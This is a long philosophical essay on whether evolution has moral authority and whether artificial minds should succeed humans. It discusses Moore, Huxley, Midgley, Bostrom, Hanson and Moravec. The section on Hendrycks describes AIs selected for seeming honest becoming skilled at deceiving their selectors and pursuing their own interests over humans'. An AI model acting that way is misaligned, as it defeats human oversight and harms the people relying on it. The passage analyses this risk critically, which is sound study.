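But Moore doubts that Spencer was a consistent hedonist. Spencer treats conduct as better if it produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain. A small amount of very happy life could contain more pleasure than an enormous amount that was barely worth living, and a consistent hedonist would then prefer the small amount. Spencer apparently also wanted more life for its own sake. Mautner's kilogram-years similarly measure the amount of life, but not whether it is pleasant.

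Moore then lists ways of connecting evolution with ethics that involve no fallacy. A person may believe that evolution has been progress, or that more evolved things tend to be better, so that being more evolved is a useful sign of being good. She may also study evolution to learn what people can achieve and how. Moore thinks these connections give biology a very small part in ethics, because anyone who wants to check whether evolution has made things better must first work out what "better" is.

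Moore rejects the view that the course of evolution is by itself a reason for people to go the same way. Richard Sutton's claim that machine succession is inevitable would not be a reason to welcome it either. Moore suspects that people respect the rise from microbes to humans because they mistake it for a law of nature, and respect laws of nature because they imagine that this agreeable process is one of them. Natural selection is a law, he says, in that certain results always follow under certain conditions. But the rise of humans happened only while conditions were right, and under other conditions the same law would produce the reverse. This diagnosis seems to fit effective accelerationism and its "will of the universe" rather well.

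Moore also shows how much people can assume when they use the word "higher". Because Europeans had survived at the expense of Native Americans, his contemporaries assumed that evolution had favoured higher races over lower ones. "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us," he remarks, but nothing in Darwin's theory implies that the survivors are better.

### The two Huxleys

Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's most famous defender, had attacked the "ethics of evolution" ten years before Moore's book. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in 1893, he denied that people could learn how to live from Darwin's theory.

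Huxley grants that moral feelings probably evolved, but points out that immoral feelings did too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing where a feeling came from doesn't show whether people should act on it. Similarly, he expects that biologists will one day explain how the sense of beauty evolved, but that their explanation won't make anything more or less beautiful.

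He also blames the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" sounds like "best", but what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest survivors there might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. (Moore later used a cooling Earth to make the same point.)

In the best-known part of the lecture, Huxley goes further and argues that societies make moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" rather than by imitating it or running away from it. He treats the struggle for existence as the heart of that process, and in that struggle people succeed by seizing whatever they can and holding on to it. Ethical conduct requires restraining oneself and helping others, and its aim is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley was also attacking the politics of contemporaries who called self-assertion a right and seriously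 debated whether a community could make its members contribute to its upkeep.

The two halves of Huxley's lecture don't fit together perfectly. If nature has no moral authority, people can't learn what is right by opposing nature any more than by copying it. Wolves, as Huxley himself notes, can hunt in packs only because they don't attack one another, and nobody should stop cooperating because wolves do it. He needs moral premises from somewhere else, and he takes them from the "general consensus" that the methods of the ape and the tiger are incompatible with sound ethics. That seems reasonable, but it means that his ethics rests on the consensus and that fighting nature is only a means of acting on it.

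The American philosopher John Dewey answered Huxley in his 1898 essay *Evolution and Ethics*. Huxley had compared civilisation to a garden, which a gardener has to defend against the wild plants outside. Dewey thought that the gardener is still part of nature and uses one part of it to control another. He also argued that the conditions to which humans must adapt now include other people, with their laws and expectations, so a ruthless person may be unfit.

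This is a good correction to Huxley's picture of nature and morality as opposing forces, but it doesn't restore evolution's moral authority. Huxley had already observed that people constantly escape punishment for breaking moral rules. Being perfectly adapted to a society of slave-owners would not make a person good. Fitness is a guide to goodness only in a society that is already good, so someone has to judge the society first.

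Julian Huxley took up the argument in his 1943 Romanes Lecture, fifty years after his grandfather gave his, and later published the two lectures together in *Evolution and Ethics* (Huxley and Huxley, 1947). He was one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory and the first director general of UNESCO, and he used the word "transhumanism" decades before Max More did. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) recounts that in February 1951 he sketched a new religion for the future and called it transhumanism.

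In the 1943 lecture he argues that his grandfather had defined the cosmic process too narrowly. In his account, evolution began with stars and chemicals, continued with living things, and now continues in human societies, where ideas pass from mind to mind and people can choose their aims. If all of this counts as evolution, ethics is the latest part of the cosmic process, and people don't need to fight that process.

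He knew that evolution goes in many directions, most of them dead ends. A parasite that has lost its eyes and limbs, for example, is unlikely to lead to much. But one line of descent kept opening up further possibilities, and it led to beings who find some experiences valuable for their own sake. He took that line as his guide, holding roughly that it is right to keep development open and wrong to block it. This is very close to making open-ended evolution a moral standard.

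In "Transhumanism", the opening essay of his 1957 book *New Bottles for New Wine*, Julian Huxley writes that humans are already determining the future direction of evolution on Earth, whether they know it or not, and that they can't refuse the job. This is hard to deny as a statement of fact, but humans still have to decide which direction evolution should take, and they may decide to stop it.

### Broad and Midgley

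The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed Julian Huxley's lecture in the journal *Mind* in 1944. He agreed that knowing how evolution works could help people predict the results of their actions, and so choose better means. But he denied that it could show them which results are good in themselves.

Broad's distinction raises a problem for the way Huxley picks out a direction in evolution. Countless lineages have evolved, and Huxley could single out the one that leads to humans only because he already valued the thought, art and love it produced. If he had valued toughness, he would have seen the lineage that leads to bacteria living in boiling springs as the main one. Because he uses his values to decide which part of evolution to follow, he can't then use evolution to justify those values.

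Huxley could reply that openness is a neutral standard, because biologists can ask which lineages went on to produce new forms without judging those forms. He would be partly right, but if the standard is neutral, he still has to explain why openness is good. His explanation was that it leads to experiences worth having, which makes openness valuable as a means.

A speaker in a later series of Gifford Lectures said that philosophers could hardly ignore the doctrine, because scientists had so much prestige. The speaker noted that Huxley had put it in a sophisticated and eclectic way, while the embryologist C. H. Waddington had put it much more bluntly. Waddington's version was easier to attack, because he more or less identified the good with the direction of evolution, which is what Moore had warned against.

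Mary Midgley thought the argument had a deeper problem than a missing premise. In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985) she describes what she calls the escalator fallacy, the picture of evolution as a single steady climb that leads to humans and will continue in the same direction after them. She traces this picture to Lamarck and Spencer. On her reading, Darwin described something more like a bush, with branches going in all directions and no guarantee that any of them would keep growing.

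One of Midgley's examples is the scientist William Day, who offered as a scientific forecast that humanity would split into several species and that one of them, "Omega man", would go beyond present human limits, perhaps with the help of machines. Midgley objects that such forecasts extend the qualities the forecaster already admires, and scientists tend to admire intelligence. She thinks these stories take the place of a religion, because people use them to explain where they came from and what their lives are for, while borrowing the authority of science.

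Her charge is harder to answer than Hume's in one respect. An author can fill a gap in an argument by stating the missing premise. But if words such as "ascent", "higher" and "advanced" already contain the value judgement, the author and the reader may both fail to notice that anything is missing. One way to check is to replace these words with neutral ones. "Machines will be a higher stage of evolution" becomes "machines will come later and will process more information", and many readers will no longer feel any duty to build them.

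But Midgley's explanation of why people believe in the escalator doesn't show that they are wrong to value what they think is at the top. Intelligence may be worth having, whoever says so. And not every defender of evolution needs the escalator, since someone who values open-ended evolution for its variety might prefer the bush.

### How defenders reply

In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal discusses the move from facts to values under the heading "The Fallacious Naturalistic Fallacy". He answers that everyone makes this move and should try to do it well. People do think this way, but that doesn't show that values follow from facts alone, because people who make the move sensibly already hold a value. A driver who slows down when she sees ice is relying on a wish not to crash. If "doing it well" means that people state and defend the value they start from, Hume would not have objected.

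A better argument, close to Vidal's, is that the is-ought gap is no special weakness of evolutionary ethics. If a value is suspect because nobody can derive it from facts, then every value is suspect. A utilitarian can't derive the goodness of happiness from psychology, and a defender of human rights can't derive those rights from anatomy. This seems right, so critics who reply only that "is doesn't imply ought" have not shown that the process claim is false.

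Modern ethical naturalists give a more ambitious answer. They hold that moral properties are natural properties, and most of them think the open-question argument fails to show otherwise. People could talk about water long before they knew it was H₂O, and could wonder whether it was a single element. The words "water" and "H₂O" refer to the same substance even though they differ in meaning. Perhaps goodness is likewise a natural property that people have to discover by investigation. Moore left no room for this possibility because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he didn't distinguish the concept of goodness from the property.

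Evolutionary ethics has become more careful too. Nuccetelli observes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists now seem able to claim that their case does not depend on defining a key ethical concept in natural terms or on inferring what people ought to do.

All this allows for the process claim but doesn't support it. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because it explained how water behaves. A naturalist who identified goodness with the continuation of evolution would likewise have to show that this explains why the things people ordinarily call good are good. It is hard to see how it could explain why a kind word to someone who is dying is good.

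The properties that moral naturalists propose look quite different from the continuation of evolution. Richard Boyd suggested a cluster of things, such as friendship, that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another. Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), judged a living thing by what its kind needs to live well, so that a wolf that won't hunt with the pack is defective. She specified that she didn't mean "function" the way evolutionary biologists do. On her view, what is good for humans depends on the kind of creature they are, which gives them no obvious reason to make way for another kind.

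### Evolution as a basic premise

A defender's simplest reply is to admit the value judgement. She can say that she regards evolution as good for its own sake, as others regard happiness, and that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. Turchin and Joslyn took more or less this position in 1989, when they wrote that people freely choose their supreme values.

The charge of hidden inference then fails, because the defender states her value judgement openly and doesn't infer it from facts. But she can no longer offer the history of life or the physics of energy as proof of it. She can still describe evolution as a critic describes a painting, hoping that other people will come to see what she sees in it. If they look carefully and remain unmoved, though, she can't tell them that they have got the science wrong.

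The most obvious alternative to her premise is that the highest good is welfare, meaning how well lives go for the beings who live them. On one imaginary planet, evolution never stops, but every creature is in pain for most of its life and each new adaptation brings a new way to suffer. On another, the creatures are happy and never change. If the continuation of evolution is the highest good, the first planet is better. Hardly anyone will accept that, and someone who replies that evolution counts only when it makes lives better is treating welfare as the more basic good.

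People also judge basic premises by how well they explain particular judgements they feel sure of. Welfare explains why torture is wrong and medicine worthwhile. The process claim explains why the end of all life would be terrible, and perhaps why a world without novelty seems sad. It doesn't explain what is wrong with torturing a hermit whose fate will make no difference to evolution. Its defender must add a separate rule against that, and then say which takes priority when the rule and evolution conflict.

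Welfare also has awkward cases. If it consists only of pleasure, the best possible world might be one where everybody lies in a warm bath for ever, blissful and idle. Many people recoil from this, and an admirer of evolution can fairly say that this is because such a world lacks variety and discovery. That is a reason to count variety and discovery as goods, but not to rank the continuation of evolution above all other goods, which is what the process claim requires.

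### Value to whom?

The journalist Sigal Samuel objects to ranking humans and machines from a cosmic vantage point. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she describes a talk in which Daniel Faggella suggested that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity may not be its best carrier. Samuel answers that value is "always value to someone," and that humans are valuable to themselves.

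This could mean that nothing has value unless somebody values it. Many philosophers agree, but successionists can too, because they value the minds they hope for. They can value those minds without living to enjoy them, just as people who want whales to survive usually want them to survive after they themselves are dead.

Samuel might instead mean that a thing is good only if it makes some being's life go better. That would refute the process claim, since evolution has no life that could go better or worse. It would not refute Faggella, who imagines AI generating experiences of bliss, because if machines really felt bliss, it would be good for them. On this reading, the objection works best against people who value evolution as such, but Samuel's main opponents at the symposium mostly want something else.

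Her remark that humans are valuable to themselves suggests another idea, that people may favour humanity because it is theirs, as parents favour their own children. This would support her conclusion, but it is a claim about loyalty. It doesn't follow from the point that value is always value to someone, since conscious machines could be valuable to themselves too.

Other philosophers deny that value needs anyone to receive it. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist. In 1973 Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he could before he died. Most people feel that the man would be doing something wrong, even though no human would be left to miss what he destroyed.

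These examples are less decisive than they seem. It is hard to imagine a beautiful world without picturing it, which makes us its observers. Routley's last man also kills animals, which are moral patients, so the example is fair only if he destroys just plants and microbes. Many people would still object to that, but perhaps less strongly.

Even if the examples succeed, they show only that something can have some value without a valuer. The process claim requires the continuation of evolution to have the most value. Later in *Principia Ethica*, Moore himself says that the value of a beautiful thing nobody sees is negligible beside the value of someone's being conscious of it. By 1912, in *Ethics*, he had come to doubt that anything could be good in itself without containing some consciousness. If he was right, a universe in which unconscious machines evolved for ever would have no final value.

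## Does evolution reliably produce what its admirers value?

Most admirers of evolution admire what it has made, such as eyes, brains, friendship and music. Biology can't establish that these things are good, and even if they are, it is unclear whether more evolution would produce more of them. The history of life seems to suggest that it would. For most of that history, all life on Earth was single-celled, and now it includes octopuses and people.

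But the record covers only one planet, and anyone who studies the history of intelligence will find that it evolved among their own ancestors, however unlikely that was. Its evolution here is therefore weak evidence that it was likely to evolve, and weaker evidence about what will happen next.

### Is there an upward trend?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life's most complex forms could have grown more complex over time even if evolution had no tendency towards complexity. He compared evolution to a drunkard staggering along a pavement, with the wall of a bar on one side and a gutter on the other. Each step is as likely to take the drunkard towards the wall as towards the gutter, but he always ends up in the gutter because he can't walk through the wall.

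The first organisms were about as simple as a living thing can be, so lineages that changed at random could spread only toward greater complexity. The most complex organism alive would therefore tend to become more complex over time, but the most common kind of organism need not change. Bacteria were the most common organisms three billion years ago, and they still are.

If evolution pushes lineages towards complexity, descendants should be more complex than their ancestors more often than not, even in lineages well away from the wall of minimum complexity. The biologist Daniel McShea tested this in mammals by measuring how much the vertebrae within a spine differ from each other. He found increases about as often as decreases, as Gould would expect.

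Other evidence is less favourable to Gould. Noel Heim and colleagues reported in 2015 that the average volume of marine animals had grown about 150-fold since the Cambrian period, which began roughly 540 million years ago. They calculated that random spread from a small starting size couldn't explain the increase. But larger animals aren't necessarily more complex, let alone more intelligent. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris points to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar eyes, and crows and apes both evolved flexible problem-solving. This is decent evidence that some of what people value is likely to appear once there are active animals, though language and technology have appeared only once.

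Gould's argument may not trouble someone who cares only about the greatest minds, since random spread also raises the maximum, though very slowly. In the simplest mathematical version, the typical distance from the wall grows with the square root of time, so doubling the distance takes four times as long. Life has had about four billion years and has perhaps one billion left, which would increase the distance by only about 12%. Culture and engineering are much faster, but people direct them, so Gould's random walk is a poor guide to where they will go.

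McShea later proposed a law that seems to contradict Gould. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase unless something opposes the increase. Their example is a new picket fence. All the pickets start out the same, but one gets a stain and another loses some paint, and after a few years no two are alike, even though nothing selected for the differences.

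The same happens to the parts of an organism. If two identical parts change independently and at random, with variance σ² in each generation, the expected square of the difference between them after t generations is 2σ²t. It keeps growing unless something pulls the parts back together. Gould attributes the upward trend to the wall. McShea and Brandon think every lineage tends upward, even far from the wall, though natural selection may cancel the tendency. They can explain the backbones by such selection, because a spine whose vertebrae varied freely would probably not work well.

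If McShea and Brandon are right, there is a law of increasing complexity, but it concerns a kind of complexity that few people value for its own sake. They count only how many kinds of parts there are, or how much the parts differ, and ignore what the parts do. By this measure an old, unevenly weathered fence is more complex than a new one, and a tumour whose cells have diverged is more complex than one whose cells are all alike.

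The evidence on intelligence is also mixed. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, observes that the lineages that have lasted longest don't have general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have been around for over 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This is a little unfair, because it compares a whole group of animals with a single species, and primates as a group have lasted much longer than 300,000 years. Klotz also cites a finding that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates. But he is right that evolution doesn't generally favor intelligence. A large brain needs a lot of energy, and in a stable environment its benefits may not make up for the extra food it requires.

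### Measuring open-endedness

Admirers might reply that they value evolution's endless novelty more than any particular product. Novelty is easier to measure than merit. In 1998, Bedau, Snyder and Packard proposed a measure of novelty that works for both fossils and computer programs.

The method begins with a choice of components, such as families of animals or the genotypes in a simulation. Each component has a counter that goes up for as long as the component persists. A high count suggests that something is well adapted, but it might just have been lucky. To correct for luck, researchers run a "shadow" of the simulation, in which births and deaths happen at the same rate but at random. They treat only the activity above the shadow's level as adaptive. (Nobody can run a shadow of the fossil record, so there they have to take long survival itself as a sign of adaptation.)

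They then follow three quantities over time: how many components exist, how quickly new components last long enough to count as adaptive, and how much activity the average component has built up. Bedau and colleagues sorted the results into three classes, in which adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) gives two conditions for the unbounded class: new adaptive activity must never stop, and either the number of components or their average activity must keep growing.

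Evolution in the fossil record since the Cambrian tested as unbounded, but evolution in Echo, a well-known simulated ecosystem by the computer scientist John Holland, did not. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports the same negative result for other artificial-life programs that Bedau tested, including Tierra, in which small programs compete for computer time.

How much diversity has grown in nature depends on the level of classification. *Diversity Evolution* notes that the growth is clearest for families and orders, while the numbers of phyla and classes, the broadest groups of animals, have stayed fairly constant for hundreds of millions of years. This may discourage admirers of evolution who hope for radically new kinds of creature. But the constancy may be partly an effect of naming, since biologists reserve "phylum" for very old branches.

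The test has also turned out to be easier to pass than its inventors intended. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models until some showed unbounded activity. He found their success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics capture. Other researchers dispute whether his models really passed. Geb, an artificial world built by the computer scientist Alastair Channon, did pass, and Channon responded by looking for weaknesses in the test. In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, he now combines five methods of analysis to look for growth in complexity as well as adaptive novelty.

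Recent attempts at open-ended artificial evolution have partly succeeded. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the first three steps of Channon's procedure to a program called the Tree of Life Simulation. They treated genes as the components and found that total activity grew without bound. But most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau in complexity, as *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) points out. López-Díaz and colleagues add that classifying a system as open-ended doesn't explain how it became so. Nobody can yet guarantee that a world of evolving machines would stay open-ended, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hand evolution over to them.

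Even a perfect test for novelty wouldn't show whether the novelty was worth having, because an ecosystem containing only parasites and their hosts could pass it.

### What happens when bacteria keep adapting

The best direct evidence about continuing adaptation comes from a laboratory experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Every day his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, so they can later thaw ancestors and make them compete with their descendants. *Simulating the host niche*, a review from September 2026, puts the total at over 80,000 generations.

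Since the flasks hardly change, one might expect the bacteria to run out of improvements. The researchers compared two curves for average fitness, w, after t generations. (Fitness here means growth rate in a direct contest, with the ancestor's set at 1.) The first curve has a ceiling and the second doesn't:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The first curve has a ceiling of about 1.70. The second, a power law, rises forever, but more and more slowly. For *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new contests using samples from the nine of the 12 populations that still suited the standard test. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations had improved.

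In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the first 50,000 generations with two definitions of fitness. The power law fitted slightly better on both. On the original definition, it accounted for 70.1% of the variation and the rival curve for 68.2%. So adaptation can probably continue for a very long time even in an unchanging environment, though it gets extremely slow. If the power law holds, fitness will reach 2 after about 286,000 generations, or some 120 years from the start, and 3 after about 20 million generations, or more than 8,000 years.

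The bacteria have mostly become better at competing for a small amount of glucose. But one of the 12 populations evolved something new, the ability to eat citrate, which had been in the flasks all along and which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

Higher fitness doesn't even mean that the population does better. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than their ancestors when each kind grows alone, although the cells are larger. In Kokko's example, a place has room for exactly two million individuals, half of an old type and half of a new type that is 70% fitter. After one contest there are about 1.26 million of the new type and 740,000 of the old. Selection favours the better competitor at every step until only the new type is left, but there are still two million individuals, and each on average just replaces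 itself, as the old type did.

### Bostrom's two bad futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution could eliminate the valuable things it has produced, as well as being unreliable at producing them. He describes two futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent things while everything people care about gradually disappears.

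The first begins with minds that run as software. Such minds could copy themselves and hand over parts of their thinking to specialised modules, much as a firm hires an outside accountant. If a standard module does arithmetic or planning better than the original mind, minds that don't use it fall behind. Bostrom worries that the most efficient arrangement might eventually be a network of modules with no conscious mind in it. Such a network might achieve great feats of engineering and scientific discovery that nobody would experience.

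In the second future the workers may still be conscious, but their lives contain nothing except work. Humans spend a lot of time on jokes, dancing, gossip and art. Bostrom suggests that some of this evolved as display, because being funny or graceful is hard to fake and so shows others that a person is healthy and clever. Future beings might be able to check each other's quality directly, for instance by inspecting a mind's code. The display would then be a waste of time, and beings who enjoyed it would compete less well than those who didn't.

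Bostrom presents these futures as possibilities, not predictions. The first depends on whether a mind can be highly intelligent without being conscious, which nobody knows. The second doesn't, because a conscious being could be bored or in pain if that made it work harder.

He thinks that, under certain conditions, only coordinated control of evolution could prevent such outcomes. A single country or company that protected play and enjoyment would lose to its rivals. He therefore considers a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level. It might be a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine, among other things. It would change what makes a lineage successful, for example by taxing beings who have given up everything worthwhile and subsidising those who haven't.

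### A 1% cost over a thousand generations

This can happen without savage competition. Imagine two lineages of equal size, such as families of software minds or colonies of settlers. The frugal lineage multiplies by R each generation. The other uses 1% of its growth for things it values for their own sake, such as music, so it multiplies by 0.99R. After n generations, the ratio of the musical lineage's size to the frugal one's is 0.99^n, whatever the value of R.

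| Generations | Musical lineage for each member of the frugal one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.0066 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 |

After 1,000 generations, there are about four musicians for every 100,000 frugal competitors. This takes 25,000 years at 25 years per generation, but it would take less than three years for software that produced a new generation every day.

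The ratio doesn't determine whether there are fewer musicians than before. If R is 1.02 and there is unlimited room, the musical lineage grows about 17,000-fold in that time, and the frugal one about 400 million-fold. Someone who cares how much music there is might welcome that growth. But in a world that can support only ten billion individuals, the number of musicians falls from five billion to about 430,000. The musicians' reproductive disadvantage therefore matters most when space or energy has run out.

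The calculation assumes that children always inherit their lineage's habits, that both lineages compete for the same resources, that neither is unusually lucky, and that the music brings no practical benefit. If these assumptions don't hold, the answer can change completely.

The result does not hold if music adds as much growth as it takes away. The musical lineage needs only slightly more than 1% extra growth to make up the loss, which it might get because its members cooperate better or get ill less often. Many things that people value probably survived in this way. Parents who love their children look after them, and curious people find food. But on this account a valued thing lasts only while it remains the most efficient way to get the benefit, and Bostrom doubts that this will stay true of art and jokes.

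The two lineages may also occupy different niches. If the musicians live on sunlight and the frugal lineage on uranium, each grows until its own supply limits it, and then the ratio stops changing. A mixed population can last even in a single niche if children sometimes differ from their parents. If one in every 10,000 children of frugal parents takes up music and passes the habit on, musicians will settle at around 1% of the population instead of dying out.

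Finally, rules may restrain competition. A 1% tax on the frugal lineage's growth would keep the ratio constant, but it would have to be enforced nearly all the time. If enforcement lapses in one generation out of ten, 100 of every 1,000 generations are unrestrained, and after 1,000 generations the musicians are down to 37 for every 100 competitors.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that expanding into space might increase the pressure, though some people hope that the vastness of space will remove it. In his model, colonists send "seeds" to stars and other "oases", where new colonies grow and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first at an empty oasis owns it. Colonies differ in what they value, act independently, and have been spreading long enough for selection to have determined which ones are at the front.

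If colonists could stay at the leading edge and still increase in number, some of them could give up a little of that growth to launch earlier or fly further, and they would pull ahead. This continues until they have no growth left to trade for speed. At a stable front, therefore, only one seed from each oasis survives, on average, to settle another. Leading colonists who spend resources on enjoyment could be overtaken by others who use those resources to arrive first.

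Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences try to catch up instead of settling down to build a stable civilisation.

The argument is valid for the situation he describes, but that situation may never arise. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to work on. If settlers crossed to distant galaxies in single journeys, there would be few generations. Starting from equal numbers, musicians with a 1% disadvantage per generation would still number about 90 for every 100 competitors after ten generations.

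A civilisation that wanted happy lives could also avoid this outcome by expanding as fast as its rivals and producing those lives only when there was nowhere left to reach. The instructions for doing so would add almost nothing to a seed's mass. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would eventually end, and even a tiny handicap would have only a limited time to add up. The colonists would have to keep their original aims for billions of years, which is hard to imagine for animals but perhaps easier for software that can check its copies for errors. Hanson listed property rights and coordination between colonies among the things his model left out. When he returned to the subject (Hanson 2008), he made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

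### Selection among AIs

A similar process could begin much sooner and closer to home. The AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to the AI systems that companies and governments choose to use. His case has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI, because competition weakens the effect of safety measures.
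2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AIs are likely to be selfish, by which he means that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. An AI could be selfish in this sense without having any feelings.

Selection can happen without genes or sex, as long as systems vary, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more widely than others. AI meets all three conditions, because companies give AIs different instructions, copy what works and drop what doesn't. Hendrycks imagines one firm whose AI must never break the law and another whose AI need only avoid getting caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones that are occasionally profitable. Over time, he thinks, firms with looser rules outcompete the rest or force them to loosen theirs. Even if some developers build altruistic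 AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that take their business.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is weaker than it looks. Hendrycks acknowledges that evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, so he has to argue that what made humans cooperate might not work between humans and AIs. People also choose which AIs to copy. Breeders made similar choices with dogs, which became friendlier to humans than wolves are. A firm whose AI breaks the law risks fines, and customers may leave if its AI lies to them. As before, whether selection favors selfishness depends on whether the disadvantages of restraint outweigh its benefits.

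Hendrycks has a good answer to the dog example, though. Breeders can see how a dog behaves, and a dog can't plan to deceive them, but people who select AIs for seeming honest may get systems that are good at seeming honest. A company may also go bankrupt for preferring a scrupulous AI, a risk breeders don't usually face when they prefer a gentle dog.

Hendrycks's remedies are to design AIs' motivations carefully, constrain their actions, and create institutions that encourage cooperation. Like Bostrom, he doesn't trust evolution to produce good outcomes without help.

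### Free evolution or its products

Free evolution may preserve the things its admirers value if those things help their bearers survive and reproduce, as parental love has so far. But it will make them rare or eliminate them if they put their bearers at a disadvantage, competitors share the same resources, and nobody restrains the competition for many generations. Nobody knows which case will apply to conscious enjoyment among artificial minds, so relying on free evolution to preserve it risks losing it.

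Evolution could continue under the controls Bostrom proposes, just as companies continue to invent things although governments forbid them to use slave labour. A rule against gaining an advantage by giving up consciousness or joy would close off some lines of development and leave a vast number open. People who value evolution for its products should therefore welcome such a rule, if it works. But the controllers would have to be able to stop violations anywhere competitors could reach, and a body that powerful might also stop other kinds of novelty, out of caution or to protect itself, which could end open-ended evolution even if enjoyment were preserved.

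Anyone who ranks open-ended evolution above everything else should prefer unconscious machines to happy beings who live under rules, if the machines would evolve more freely and for longer. She can reply, as Teilhard would have, that evolution without consciousness is worthless. But then she also values consciousness, and she has a reason to restrain evolution whenever the two conflict.

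## Are artificial minds our offspring?

Most parents are glad when their children outlive them, and many are glad when their children outdo them. If artificial minds were humanity's children, people might have reason to feel the same way about machines that surpass them. Writers have compared machines to offspring since shortly after Darwin, though not always approvingly.

### From Butler to Minsky

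In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, in which small watches had descended from bulky clocks. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, but he ended the letter by calling for immediate war to the death against every machine.

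Butler was at least half joking, but he took the biology seriously enough to answer the obvious objection that machines can't have young. He replied, through an imaginary treatise on machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody denies that clover reproduces. The reply is clever, but it doesn't make machines our offspring. In this comparison, the watch descends from the clock, and the watchmaker has the role of the bee, which isn't the parent of the clover it pollinates.

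In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal suggested that humans might first live an ordinary life, as a kind of larva, and then have their brains moved into mechanical bodies. The brains could join into a compound mind that replaced its members as they died, and so might live forever. Bernal called normal man an evolutionary dead end and thought mechanical man was the true continuation of evolution. People who kept their bodies might stay behind on Earth in what amounted to a well-run zoo. Bernal's mechanical successors would be the same people at a later stage of life rather than their children.

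Around 1990 the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted in "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution" that people would design artificial organisms within 50 to 100 years. Unlike Butler's machines, these organisms would reproduce and evolve by themselves. They would change very fast, because they could deliberately pass on improvements they had made during their lives. Farmer and Belin thought the organisms might be humanity's most beautiful creation or the ugliest disaster on Earth, and urged people to start shaping them at once. If Farmer and Belin were right, people would design only the first generation and have little say over the character of its descendants.

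Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in *Scientific American* in 1994 whether robots would inherit the Earth. He answered that they would, but that they would be our children. Much of his argument is about replacing brains. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had estimated that people store about two bits of new information a second. At that rate, someone who learned for 12 hours a day for 100 years would store about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Minsky thought that engineers could eventually build better brains, and that people owed it to all the creatures whose struggles had produced their minds not to let that work go to waste. But those creatures were trying to survive, not to produce better minds, so it is hard to see how people could owe it to them to build robots.

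### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison famous in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people already pass on much of what matters to them through culture rather than genes, and that machines could eventually carry all of it. Humans would then fade away like aged parents, while their artificial children remembered them.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor", the phrase Daniel Faggella now uses, or transformed itself into something new. He expected robots to take over all essential work by about the middle of this century. Humans would live on pensions they had voted themselves, funded by taxes on automated companies. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would have to leave Earth and give up their legal standing as a human being.

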